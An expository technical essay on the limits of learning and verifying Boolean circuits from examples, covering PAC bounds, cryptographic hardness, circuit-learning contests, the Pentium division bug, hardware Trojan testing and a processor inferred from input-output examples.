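Counting the functions in a class does not work for infinite classes, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, and it can overstate how rich finite ones are. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed instead the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a matching function for every way of assigning outputs to them.

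Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d functions, so d is at most log₂|H|, or about 24,100 for 1,000 gates and 64 inputs. It is also at least 1,024, because 1,000 gates are enough to compute any function of ten bits. (A tree of 255 selectors, with three gates each, uses eight of the bits to choose among functions of the other two.)

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2016) gave a learner that needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples for any class. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, 1989) had already shown that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

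A simple construction shows why. One of d shattered inputs has probability 1−4ε, and the other d−1 share the remaining 4ε equally. Coin flips determine the target's outputs on these rare inputs. On average, (d−1)/2 out of (d−1)/(8ε) examples land on rare inputs, so the learner misses at least half of the rare inputs. The missed inputs have an average total probability of at least 2ε, and any learner gets half of them wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least ε. For d = 1,024 and ε = 10^-3, about 128,000 examples can still leave an average error rate of 0.1%.

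Crude counting accounts for part of the wide gap between 128,000 and 10.8 million examples for 1,000-gate circuits. The lower figure is for the least favourable target and distribution. Many real targets need far fewer examples, but the learner cannot assume this without further evidence.

### When no circuit in the class fits

Sometimes no circuit in the class fits every example, because the target is too complex for the size limit or because some recorded outputs are wrong. In this case, called agnostic learning, the goal is to find a circuit whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in H.

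It is enough if every circuit's observed error rate lies within ε/2 of its true one, since the circuit with the fewest observed errors is then at most ε worse than the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, one circuit misses that margin with probability at most 2e^(−Nε²/2). Summing over the class gives

N ≥ 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε².

For the 1,000-gate example this is 33 billion examples, 2,000 times as many as before.

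The square appears because the learner now has to compare error rates. When a perfect circuit exists, a single failure rules out a circuit with a 0.1% error rate, and that failure usually turns up within a few thousand examples. If the best circuit is wrong on 10% of inputs and another is wrong on 10.1%, both fail often, and telling them apart takes hundreds of thousands of examples. The number of examples needed falls back towards 1/ε when the best circuit in the class is nearly perfect.

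### Enough data, but no way to find the circuit

A test bench that runs a million examples per second collects 16.7 million examples in 17 seconds. Finding a 1,000-gate circuit that fits them is much harder, because the class has about 10^7258 descriptions.

Checking whether a given circuit fits the examples is quick, so finding one is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P equalled NP, all such problems would be easy to solve, and a learner could always find a small fitting circuit efficiently. Any proof that learning is hard therefore needs an unproved assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes P versus NP as still open on December 3, 2026, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it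 soon.

The usual assumptions come from cryptography. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built families of pseudorandom functions, with one function for each secret key. Each function is easy to compute with the key, but without it no efficient algorithm can tell the function apart from a truly random one. The construction uses a generator that stretches a random-looking string of k bits to 2k bits. The generator is first applied to the key. If the first input bit is 0, the left half of the result is kept, and if it is 1, the right half is kept. The generator is then applied to that half for the next input bit, and so on until no bits are left. An n-bit input takes only n steps, although the function's truth table has 2^n rows.

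No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because one that predicted their outputs on new inputs noticeably better than a coin flip could be used to distinguish them from truly random functions. We would train it on an unknown function and test its predictions on a few new inputs. It would be right half the time if the function were truly random, and more often if it were pseudorandom. The argument holds even if the learner chooses its own inputs and may return any kind of circuit.

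The obstacle is computing time, not a lack of data. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 possible functions, so ln|H| is about 89, and about 103,000 examples are enough for ε = 10^-3 and δ = 10^-6. Any key that fits those examples probably has an error of at most ε, but no known method finds one in a feasible time.

Kearns and Valiant extended the result to simpler circuits in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). In a public-key system such as RSA, anyone can encrypt, so an attacker can encrypt random bits to collect any number of ciphertexts paired with the correct plaintext bits. These pairs are examples of the decryption function, which has a small circuit for whoever holds the private key. A learner that could find such a circuit from the examples could read other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant arranged the calculation so that even Boolean formulas,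 which are circuits where each gate feeds at most one other gate, can decrypt. If breaking RSA or factoring large numbers is hard, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on every small formula.

Both results concern targets designed to be hard. They rule out a method that works for every small circuit, but do not show that adders or processors are hard to learn.

### What the AI results of autumn 2026 leave standing

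AI systems attacked several of these assumptions in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's exponent is of order n·log log n/√(log n). Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. The results on learning assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial. Its exponent would still be n/2 when n = 2^256, assuming base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released earlier that month solved many problems in theoretical computer science, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of them brings P versus NP closer to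 an answer.

In November, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two structured lattice problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The attack needs lattices with an extremely large algebraic structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the attack does not break deployed systems because they use much smaller structures.

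*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on lattices without that structure, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them. Klivans and Sherstov used such lattices in 2006 for another proof that learning is hard, and that proof's assumption has not been broken.

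The status of factoring and RSA, on which Kearns and Valiant rely, is less clear. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from advice by the US National Security Agency that 256-bit elliptic curves, a different basis for encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency did not list RSA among the systems of concern and still accepts it as a stopgap.

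Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then walked this back and told them to follow the agency's guidelines. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of the rumours of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm as of November 25.

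So no public result refutes the assumptions behind Kearns and Valiant's theorem, but there is less reason to trust them than there was a year earlier. They also fail against a learner with a large quantum computer, which could factor efficiently with Shor's algorithm. The result on pseudorandom functions is much safer. It assumes only that some function is easy to compute and hard to invert, because cryptographers can build a suitable generator from any such function. To overturn it, someone would have to break every candidate function, including those based on unstructured lattices.

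### Checking a circuit that someone else found

A proposed circuit can be tested quickly even when finding a good one is infeasible. For the 128-bit-key function above, 13,816 fresh tests without a failure certify a circuit from any source at ε = 10^-3 and δ = 10^-6, and running them takes a fraction of a second.

In the agnostic case, fresh tests establish less. Suppose a contractor delivers a circuit with a 12% error rate and claims that no circuit within the size limit does better. About 7 million fresh tests can confirm the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points, but they can't show whether a circuit within the limit has an error rate of 8%. Finding out by learning from scratch could take billions of examples.

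*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) addressed this problem, calling it PAC verification. An untrusted learner, the prover, proposes a circuit and answers questions from a verifier that has few examples. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1−δ, accept a circuit within ε of the best in the class. However the prover cheats, the verifier must accept a circuit that is not within ε of the best with probability at most δ.

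How many examples this saves depends on the class. The four researchers found one class for which the verifier needs far fewer examples than a learner would, even if the prover sends only one message, and another for which verifying takes almost as many examples as learning. They also gave a protocol for functions that can be written as a weighted sum of a few parities (a parity is the XOR of some of the input bits). In this protocol, the prover can query the target on any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier includes among its questions some inputs whose outputs it already knows. The prover cannot tell which ones they are, so it risks being caught whenever it gives a false answer.

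*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for further classes of Boolean functions. In the protocol for functions that depend on only k of their n inputs, the verifier needs on the order of 2^k random examples, regardless of n. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) extended PAC verification from learning to other statistical algorithms, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024).

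These protocols rely on the structure of their classes, and most assume uniformly random inputs, so they don't apply to arbitrary 1,000-gate circuits. PAC verification can reduce the data and computation the verifier needs, but the prover must still find a good circuit, so verification doesn't make a pseudorandom target learnable.

### Two contests in circuit learning

In a contest at the 2019 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD), teams received a black box with many input bits and had to produce a compact circuit that imitated it. *Circuit Learning for Logic Regression on High Dimensional Boolean Space* (2020) describes the winning method, which beat the other entries on both accuracy and circuit size. The method first tried to match the box against templates of common functions, then grew a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about single input bits. The PAC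 bounds do not apply to the teams' training data because the teams could choose their inputs.

In the 2020 contest at the International Workshop on Logic and Synthesis (IWLS), which Rai and colleagues describe, the random examples for each function came as a training set and a validation set of 6,400 each, and circuits could have at most 5,000 AND gates, with free inversions. The functions included output bits of adders, multipliers, dividers and square-root circuits, pieces of real chip designs, and image-recognition tasks. These are the results of five of the ten teams:

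| Team | Main methods | Average held-out accuracy | Average AND gates | Validation accuracy minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner) | Templates, random forests, networks of lookup tables | 88.69% | 2,518 | 1.86 points |
| 7 | Templates, decision trees, boosted trees | 87.50% | 1,168 | 0.05 points |
| 2 | Decision trees and rule lists | 85.95% | 732 | 8.70 points |
| 10 | Decision trees at most eight questions deep | 80.25% | 140 | 3.86 points |
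| 6 | Randomly wired lookup tables | 62.40% | 356 | 0.88 points |

Team 2 trained on both sets, so its validation score measured agreement with training data and overstated the held-out accuracy by almost nine points.

For most functions, at least one team's circuit reached 100% accuracy, but for several, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Taking the best circuit for each function from all ten teams gives an average accuracy of 91% with about 1,141 gates. Accepting about one percentage point less accuracy cuts the size to 537 gates.

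The sample was far too small for a guarantee based on counting gates. The top bit of a sum of two 256-bit numbers takes about 1,000 two-input gates, and with 12,800 examples the union bound on the error rate of a circuit that size is above 100%. The held-out test gave a much tighter bound. With 95% confidence, a circuit with no errors on 6,400 fresh examples has an error rate below 0.047%, or below 0.083% if someone picked it as the best of ten entries.

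Templates explain much of the winner's success. Random forests, lookup tables and a standard logic minimizer all failed on many adders, multipliers and square-root circuits. Team 1 got further by sorting the examples and recognising the arithmetic by eye, which worked because the organizers had listed the input bits in regular order. With an Occam bound, this kind of knowledge can lead to a stronger guarantee. If a learner fixes a library of 1,000 standard circuits in advance and one of them fits all 12,800 examples, that circuit's error rate is at most 0.16%, and the chance that this bound fails is one in a million. Team 1 could not have claimed that bound, because it chose its templates after studying the contest's examples.

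Other failures came from the search method. Decision trees could not learn the XOR of 16 bits because no single bit is correlated with the output, so no first split appears to help. Yet each example of a parity gives a linear equation, and someone who suspected a parity could solve for it from a few dozen examples. For large multipliers, the obstacle was probably the size limit. Team 1 thought it almost impossible to fit an accurate multiplier with more than 100 inputs into 5,000 gates, which would make this an agnostic problem.

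After the contest, Team 1 tried decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees but let different branches share their later parts. The diagrams learned the XOR of up to 24 bits from 6,400 examples and reached 98% accuracy on the second-highest bit of a sum of two numbers of any width. For a sum of four numbers, the best version exceeded 95%; for six, it reached 85% to 90%; and for eight, it did no better than chance. These figures depend on reading the input bits in the right order, from the most significant down. A decision tree that had scored above 90% on an adder in the contest fell to 59% when the team shuffled its inputs. If a learner can query the circuit as a black box, as in the ICCAD contest, it might be able to recover the order by flipping one input bit at a time.

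## Why a very accurate circuit can still fail

A circuit can pass every random test that is practical to run and still fail at what its users need it to do. The simplest example involves a point function, which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others.

### One wrong input

Suppose the target is a point function, which outputs 1 on exactly one n-bit input, and the learned circuit always outputs 0. The circuit is wrong on one input out of 2^n, so its error rate under uniform inputs is 2^-n. A tester who tries q different random inputs finds the fault with probability q/2^n. For 20 bits, half a million tests find it with probability of about 50%. For 64 bits, a year of testing at a billion inputs per second finds it with probability 0.17%.

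Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help if the special input could be anywhere. Until the tester tries it, every answer is 0, and each 0 rules out only the input just tried. If the special input is equally likely to be any of the 2^n inputs, any plan for testing q different inputs finds it with probability q/2^n. A tester who already knows where it is needs only one test. Some logic-locking schemes rely on such inputs being hard to find, and make a wrong key give wrong outputs on very few inputs.

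### The equality comparator

An equality comparator takes two words and outputs whether they are the same. For two 64-bit words there are 2^128 possible pairs, of which 2^64 are equal. A circuit that always outputs "different" is wrong on every equal pair, but the probability that a random pair is equal is only 2^-64, or about 5 in 10^20. An electronic lock that used this circuit to compare a typed code with the stored code would never open.

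A single equal pair exposes this fault, but mixing equal pairs with random ones does not catch every fault. A comparator that ignores the last bit of each word is right on all equal pairs. It fails only on pairs that differ in that bit alone, which again make up 2^-64 of the total. To catch such faults, the tester needs pairs that differ in exactly one position, for each of the 64 positions. People think of these tests because they know what the circuit is for, which someone with only a black box and random examples may not know.

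Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, reports random tests of a circuit like this. The method learns small logic functions and joins them into larger circuits, with these results:

| Circuit | Tests | Errors | Stated bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit adder | 3.3 million | 0 | 9.1 × 10^-7 |
| 64-bit adder | 6.5 million | 0 | 4.6 × 10^-7 |
| 64-bit comparator | 100,000 | 0 | 3.0 × 10^-5 |
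| 128-bit equality | 100,000 | 0 | 3.0 × 10^-5 |

The bounds come from the rule of three. Pavlov calls the testing randomized but does not state how the inputs were drawn. If they were uniformly random pairs of 128-bit words, the probability that at least one of the 100,000 pairs was equal is about 3 × 10^-34, so a circuit that always answered "different" would almost certainly have produced the same last row. If equal pairs were deliberately included, the tests were much more demanding, but the bound applies to that mixture of inputs.

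A better reason to trust these circuits is that Pavlov built them from parts with three input bits and checked the parts on all eight possible inputs. In an adder, one part computes the XOR of two bits and the incoming carry, and another computes their majority, which is the outgoing carry. If both parts are right on all eight inputs and the wiring is right, a correct carry into one position gives a correct carry into the next. By induction, the whole adder is right on every input. An equality circuit can work the same way, with a part that combines the result so far with the next pair of bits.

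That leaves the wiring for the random tests to check. They work well for adders, because cutting the carry between two middle positions makes nearly half of all random sums wrong. They work badly for equality circuits, because two random words almost always differ in many positions, so the correct answer is "different" and one bad connection rarely changes it. With 128-bit words, a fault in the wiring of the hundredth pair of bits shows up only when the other 127 pairs all match. Random tests can also miss faults in circuits that decide which of two numbers is larger. A 64-bit version that reads only the top 32 bits of each number is wrong on about one random pair in 8.6 billion, so it would almost certainly pass 100,000 tests.

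The circuits' guarantee for every input comes from the exhaustive checks and the induction, and it holds only if the wiring is correct. Pavlov instead writes that the circuits retain "formal guarantees through statistical verification".

### Many uses and different inputs

Rare errors matter because a circuit may run a great many times, its inputs in use may differ from those in testing, or someone may deliberately choose an input that makes it fail.

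The simplest reason a very accurate circuit can still fail is repeated use. If its error rate is one in a billion and a million customers each use it a thousand times, they can expect about one error in total.

The effect of different inputs is harder to predict, but there is a general bound. Let D be the test distribution and Q the operating distribution. Let E be the set of inputs on which the circuit is wrong, so that its total probability under D is ε. Let R be the largest value of Q(x)/D(x) over all inputs x. Then Q(x) ≤ R·D(x) for every x, and adding this up over E gives

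error rate under Q ≤ R·ε.

If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, an error rate of 10^-9 in testing means an error rate of at most 10^-8 in use. We cannot lower this bound without knowing which inputs cause errors, because they may all be inputs that are ten times as common in use as in testing.

The bound is useless when Rε is 1 or more, since no error rate exceeds 1. If some input occurs in use but never in testing, R is infinite. Even without such an input, R can be enormous. Suppose half the pairs given to a 64-bit equality comparator in use are equal, with all equal pairs equally likely. Each equal pair then has probability 2^-65 in use and 2^-128 in uniform testing, so R is 2^63. For a circuit that always answers "different", Rε is 2^63 × 2^-64, or one half, which is its error rate in use. But testing could never show that ε is as low as 2^-64. If 100,000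 passing tests support a bound of 3 × 10^-5 on ε, using that bound makes Rε about 3 × 10^14.

The same thing happens whenever some input bits stay fixed in use. If 28 of a circuit's 128 input bits are fixed and the other 100 are random, uniform testing gives an R of 2^28, or about 268 million.

The bound can still be useful when a few inputs are far more common in use than in the tests. If inputs more than R times as common have a total probability η in use, the error rate in use is at most Rε + η. The tester can also prepare for several kinds of use by choosing one of k input distributions for each test, with equal probability. No input is then more than k times as common under any of these distributions as in the tests, so R is at most k. For the comparator, we could mix random pairs, equal pairs and pairs that differ in one bit. This takes three times as many tests for the same bound,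 but it covers all three kinds of input. It doesn't protect against uses that nobody thought of in advance.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a fault whose effects depended heavily on how people used it. The chip divides using a form of long division in base 4, with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, it uses seven bits of the remainder p and four bits of the divisor d to look up the next digit q in a table, then computes the new remainder, 4(p − qd).

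The negative digits let the table work from rounded values, because a later digit can compensate for one that is slightly too high. But Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that the remainder's size must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor. If a wrong digit takes the remainder past that limit, later digits cannot correct the answer.

Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 when they should have held 2. When the chip reached one of them, it subtracted nothing and multiplied the remainder by four, which took the remainder far past the limit. Intel blamed a script that had left out the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), based on a microscope study of the chip, instead identifies 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and argues that Intel used the wrong mathematical boundary for part of the table. Intel had put 0 in every entry it thought the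 chip would never use. To fix the bug, it put 2 in all the unused entries, which also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

Errors are much rarer than the one in every few hundred divisions that five bad entries in 2,048 might suggest. Edelman shows that the chip can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only when the divisor has 1s in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point. These conditions are necessary, but even together they rarely lead to an error. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap gives an error rate of 1.14 × 10^-10 on random operands, or about one in 9 billion, and reports that it agreed with more than a trillion test divisions by Intel.

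A test of a billion random divisions would have missed the bug 89% of the time. If the test found no errors, the rule of three would give an error rate of at most 3 × 10^-9 with 95% confidence, and that bound would have been true even though the chip had the bug.

Intel's testers found the Pentium's division bug in mid-1994, and the company quietly began to correct the design. In October, Nicely, a mathematics professor working with reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed that three Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Other users could easily check for the bug by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727. This should give back 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579.

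Intel published its estimate of the risk in a white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994). IBM Research (1994) soon produced a very different one:

| Assumption or result | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per spreadsheet user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors for one user | 27,000 years | 24 days |

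IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, and its estimate of the number of divisions was 4,200 times Intel's. So they disagreed mostly about how much people use division, and less about which numbers they divide.

IBM argued, with good reason, that simple decimal calculations produce dangerous divisors far more often than random bit patterns do. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out very slightly below 3. The binary form of the result has a long run of 1s, which makes a divisor dangerous. IBM counted divisors with one of the five bad leading patterns followed by 32 more 1s. About one in 13 billion random bit patterns fits this description, but IBM found between one in 3,000 and one in 250 among the results of simple decimal calculations. It settled on estimates of one dangerous divisor in 1,000 and, for each dangerous divisor, one bad numerator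 in 100,000, which gives one error in 100 million divisions.

The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt called such numbers "bruised integers". According to Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt calculated an error rate of one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers, somewhat lower than Intel's figure. The rate could rise to one in a million with bruised integers, and to one in a few thousand in the most vulnerable applications. The error rate from the same five table entries therefore varied by a factor of about ten million, depending on the inputs.

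Gwennap thought IBM had greatly exaggerated the danger to ordinary users. Whole numbers, the most common operands, cannot trigger the bug directly. Recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, so it adds few new chances of error. To perform 4.2 million different divisions a day, a user would need a spreadsheet with millions of changing numbers. Gwennap considered IBM's rate of one in 100 million an extreme upper bound. Engineers faced more risk, since some of their programs could perform 100 million divisions a day and get a wrong answer about every three months.

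Later experience mostly supports Gwennap about ordinary use. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), by the makers of the mathematical software Mathematica, reports that their large set of routine tests never triggered the bug naturally and that no user had encountered it in actual work. *Intel's $475 million error* suggests that Nicely may have been the only person to notice it in real use. However, errors in the later digits of a result are easy to miss, so the lack of complaints does not show that none occurred.

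The trade editorial *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem* pointed out that even Intel's estimate of one error per user in 27,000 years meant ten errors a year among 270,000 users. IBM, which sold a competing processor, warned that a company with 500 Pentium computers could see as many as 20 mistakes a day, and stopped shipping its own Pentium computers. A week later, Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

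Better-chosen tests might have caught the bug. Edelman recommends a division tester by William Kahan that concentrates on numbers near the boundaries between table regions, where mistakes are most likely. But Edelman also quotes Pratt's warning that designers who believe a table entry is unreachable will not write a test for it, so a mistake in the design leaves the same gap in the tests.

### When someone chooses the input

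An attacker who knows one input on which a circuit fails can use it every time. The operating distribution then puts all its probability on that input, and the error rate in use is 100%. For uniform tests of n input bits, R is 2^n, so Rε is below 1 only if ε is below 2^-n. Even one wrong input makes ε at least 2^-n, so ε must be zero. To withstand an attacker who can find and supply any input, a circuit must therefore be correct on every input.

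Hardware Trojans are the best-studied example. A Trojan is a malicious addition to a chip, made by someone with access to the design or the factory. It has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, such as changing an output or leaking a secret. A common type of trigger fires only when several signals inside the chip all take values they seldom have. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) calculate how often such a trigger fires if each signal takes its rare value on one random input in ten. If the signals are independent, a trigger with four of them fires on one in 10,000 random inputs, and a trigger with 12 fires on one in 10^12.

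Testers cannot try every possible trigger. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues) estimated that a circuit of only 451 gates has about 10^9 possible triggers with up to four signals. It therefore proposed tests that make rare signal values occur more often. The program first simulates the clean design on random inputs to find signals that rarely take one of their values. It then flips input bits one at a time, keeping each change that brings more of these signals to their rare values, until each signal has taken its rare value at least N times.

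Suppose a trigger fires only when two independent signals both take rare values, each of which appears on 1% of random inputs. In 100,000 random tests, the first signal takes its rare value about 1,000 times, and in about ten of those cases the second signal does too, so the trigger fires. If the program can make the first signal take its rare value 1,000 times with far fewer tests, the trigger should still fire about ten times. The advantage shrinks for larger triggers. If the trigger needs four such signals, the expected number of firings in those 1,000 cases is only 0.001. Chakraborty and colleagues matched or beat the detection rate of random tests on their benchmark circuits while using about 85% fewer tests on average.

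To expose a Trojan, a test input must fire its trigger and produce a wrong output that the tester can see. In one benchmark, 100,000 random inputs fired 93% of a sample of four-signal triggers but exposed only 30% of the Trojans.

Gohil and colleagues went further by looking for large groups of signals that can all take their rare values at once. They trained a learning program to build the groups and used a SAT solver to find an input for each. For a small processor of the MIPS type, the largest group had 53 signals. A single test that sets all 53 fires every trigger made from four of them, which is 292,825 triggers. They compared these tests with random ones on 100 randomly placed Trojans per circuit, each with a four-signal trigger:

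| Circuit | Gates | Random tests | Triggers fired | Targeted tests | Triggers fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 775 | 5,306 | 10% | 8 | 100% |
| c6288 | 2,416 | 3,205 | 54% | 2,096 | 99% |
| s35932 | 4,736 | 3,083 | 99% | 6 | 100% |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 25,000 | 0% | 1,304 | 97% |

Random tests did almost as well as targeted tests on s35932, but they fired none of the triggers in the processor. Targeted tests fired 97% of the randomly placed triggers there. That figure is not the probability that a chip that passes is free of Trojans, and an attacker who knows how the tests work can pick a trigger they miss.

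Which signals count as rare also depends on the inputs. *COVERT* (2026) describes measuring rarity while a processor runs a varied set of ordinary programs. The measure for a single-bit signal is how often it takes its less common value, and for a group of wires, how often the value changes. *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023) proposes designs with fewer rare signals, which give an attacker fewer places to hide a Trojan and make the remaining signals easier for testers to activate.

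Some triggers do not depend on rare signals. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) notes that a trigger may respond to just one of the 2^n combinations of n input bits, which makes it a point function. Each input bit is 1 about half the time, so a list of rare signals does not lead the tester to that combination. Reading the circuit can work better, because a gate structure that checks many inputs at once looks suspicious.

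Trojan testers can usually read a clean design and are testing a chip that may contain something extra, whereas someone checking a learned circuit against a black-box target can read only the learned circuit. Rare signals in that circuit may help the tester find something the learner wrongly added, but not behaviour the learner left out. For example, the comparator that always answers "different" needs no internal signals, so rare-signal tests have nothing to target.

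### When average accuracy is enough

For many uses, a few errors are acceptable. If the circuit's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε, inputs in use follow that same distribution, and each error causes a loss of at most L, then the average loss per use is at most Lε. When L is small and nobody is trying to make the circuit fail, average accuracy is the right measure, and demanding correctness on every input may waste time and money.

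Image recognition has no formal standard of correctness to prove, because nobody has an exact specification of what a cat looks like. Pavlov describes earlier work in which a network of 61 million logic gates correctly classified 86.29% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Someone sorting holiday photographs mainly needs to know how many similar photographs the circuit will get right. Small numerical errors can also be harmless in graphics. Gwennap thought that a Pentium error might change a single pixel by too little for anyone to see.

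If Intel was right that a typical user would see a division error once in 27,000 years, replacing the chip made an ordinary office computer hardly any more reliable. Gwennap cites estimates that a Pentium would fail from physical wear about once in 200 years, and eight megabytes of memory about once in 700. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly accepts Intel's analysis and calls the replacement a huge expense for very little benefit.

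But physical failures usually crash the machine, while the Pentium division bug gave a wrong answer without warning. Repeating the calculation did not reveal the error, since the same two numbers always produced the same wrong answer, and neither did checking it on another faulty Pentium. Such errors are especially serious in a processor, which can store a wrong result and use it in later calculations.

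## A processor learned from examples and its claim of thirteen nines

In December 2021, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent a factory the design of a processor that a program had inferred from input-output examples. The chip, later named Enlightenment-1, follows RISC-V, an open instruction set, which defines the instructions a processor must carry out. Cheng and colleagues described the chip in a 2023 preprint, and Cheng, Jin and colleagues published a conference version, *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, in 2024. Both papers claim thirteen nines of accuracy on validation tests, or an error rate below 10^-13.

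The preprint defines the target as an oracle φ that maps n input bits to m output bits. The learner may query φ at most N times and must then build a function ψ that agrees with φ on a fraction 1−ε of all 2^n inputs, with ε close to zero. This definition requires a low error rate under the uniform distribution but includes no failure probability.

The conference version instead requires that, for every input x, φ(x) = ψ(x) with probability at least 1−ε. A finished circuit is either right or wrong on a given input, so this amounts to correctness on every input, unless the probability refers to the random examples used in learning. The reported accuracy matches neither definition exactly, because the validation tests came mainly from real programs rather than uniformly random inputs.

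### Growing a diagram from guesses

In a decision diagram, like those that Team 1 tried after the 2020 contest, each node looks at one input bit and sends the calculation down one of two branches, and every path ends at a constant 0 or 1. A Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD) is an unfinished version, in which a guessed constant stands in for each unexplored part. The learner builds it in four steps:

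1. **Guess.** Start with a single leaf for each output bit, and give it the constant that fits the sampled outputs best.
2. **Expand.** Replace a leaf with a node that looks at one input bit, and guess a new constant on each side. The learner picks the bit that improves accuracy on the samples most.
3. **Merge.** If two leaves give the same output on every sampled input, treat them as the same function and keep only one.
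4. **Verify and repair.** Test the circuit. If it fails, draw more examples and go back to expanding.

The learner also groups similar output bits and expands them together, because they are likely to share parts. It measures similarity by the number of nodes saved when one diagram computes both outputs. The team calls this saving the "Boolean distance", although a larger distance means the two outputs have more in common.

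Both versions illustrate the method with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, a and b. The sum has nine bits, c8 down to c0, so the diagram starts as nine guessed constants. In the preprint's figures, separate diagrams for c8 and c7 take 23 and 43 nodes, while a shared diagram takes 46, which saves 20. Pairing c8 with c4 would save only 11, so the learner groups c8 with c7. It then compares the possible input bits on 400 samples and expands on a7 and b7, the top bits of the two numbers.

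This gives four leaves for c8 and four for c7. If a7 and b7 are both 0, c8 must be 0, and if both are 1, c8 must be 1. If they differ, c8 equals the carry from the lower seven positions. The output c7 equals that carry when a7 and b7 are the same and its opposite when they differ. The eight leaves therefore reduce to two constants and two unknown functions, the carry and its opposite. The learner finds such matches by comparing outputs on 10,000 samples. The finished adder has 139 nodes, compared with about 65,536 if the learner expands bits in random order and never groups or merges.

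Both papers misdescribe one of these merges. They say c8 and c7 are equal when a7 and b7 differ, but the two bits are always opposite in that case. For example, 128 + 0 = 128 gives c8 = 0 and c7 = 1. Any one such sample would reveal the error, so the mistake is probably in the write-up, not the program.

### The chip and the two sets of figures

The team trained Enlightenment-1 on fewer than 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) examples in less than five hours on 68 servers. The chip, made with 65-nanometre technology, runs at 300 MHz, boots Linux and runs the SPEC CINT2000 benchmark programs. On Dhrystone, a small speed test, it performs about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The team's own engineers had spent about 5,000 hours designing a processor with the same behaviour by hand.

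The two versions differ on several details:

| Detail | 2023 preprint | 2024 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 1,798 in the introduction, 1,789 in the results | 1,789, but 1,798 in the count of possible examples |
| Gates | More than 4 million | 4,272,680 |
| Examples used | Fewer than 2^40 | Fewer than 2^40 in the results, about 10^40 in the problem statement |
| An error rate of 10^-13 as a percentage | Thirteen nines | Thirteen nines in most places, fifteen in one |
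| Size of the validation | More than a billion instructions | Not stated for this chip |

Most of these look like slips, but the size of the validation matters because the validation programs come closest to a fresh test of the finished circuit.

It is also unclear what counts as one example. Both versions give the number of possible examples as 1,826 × 2^1798, which counts each of the 1,826 output bits separately. If the training total is counted the same way, 2^40 examples amount to about 600 million complete input-output pairs. The calculations below use the more generous reading, that each example contains all the output bits.

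### Expansion and the road to 100%

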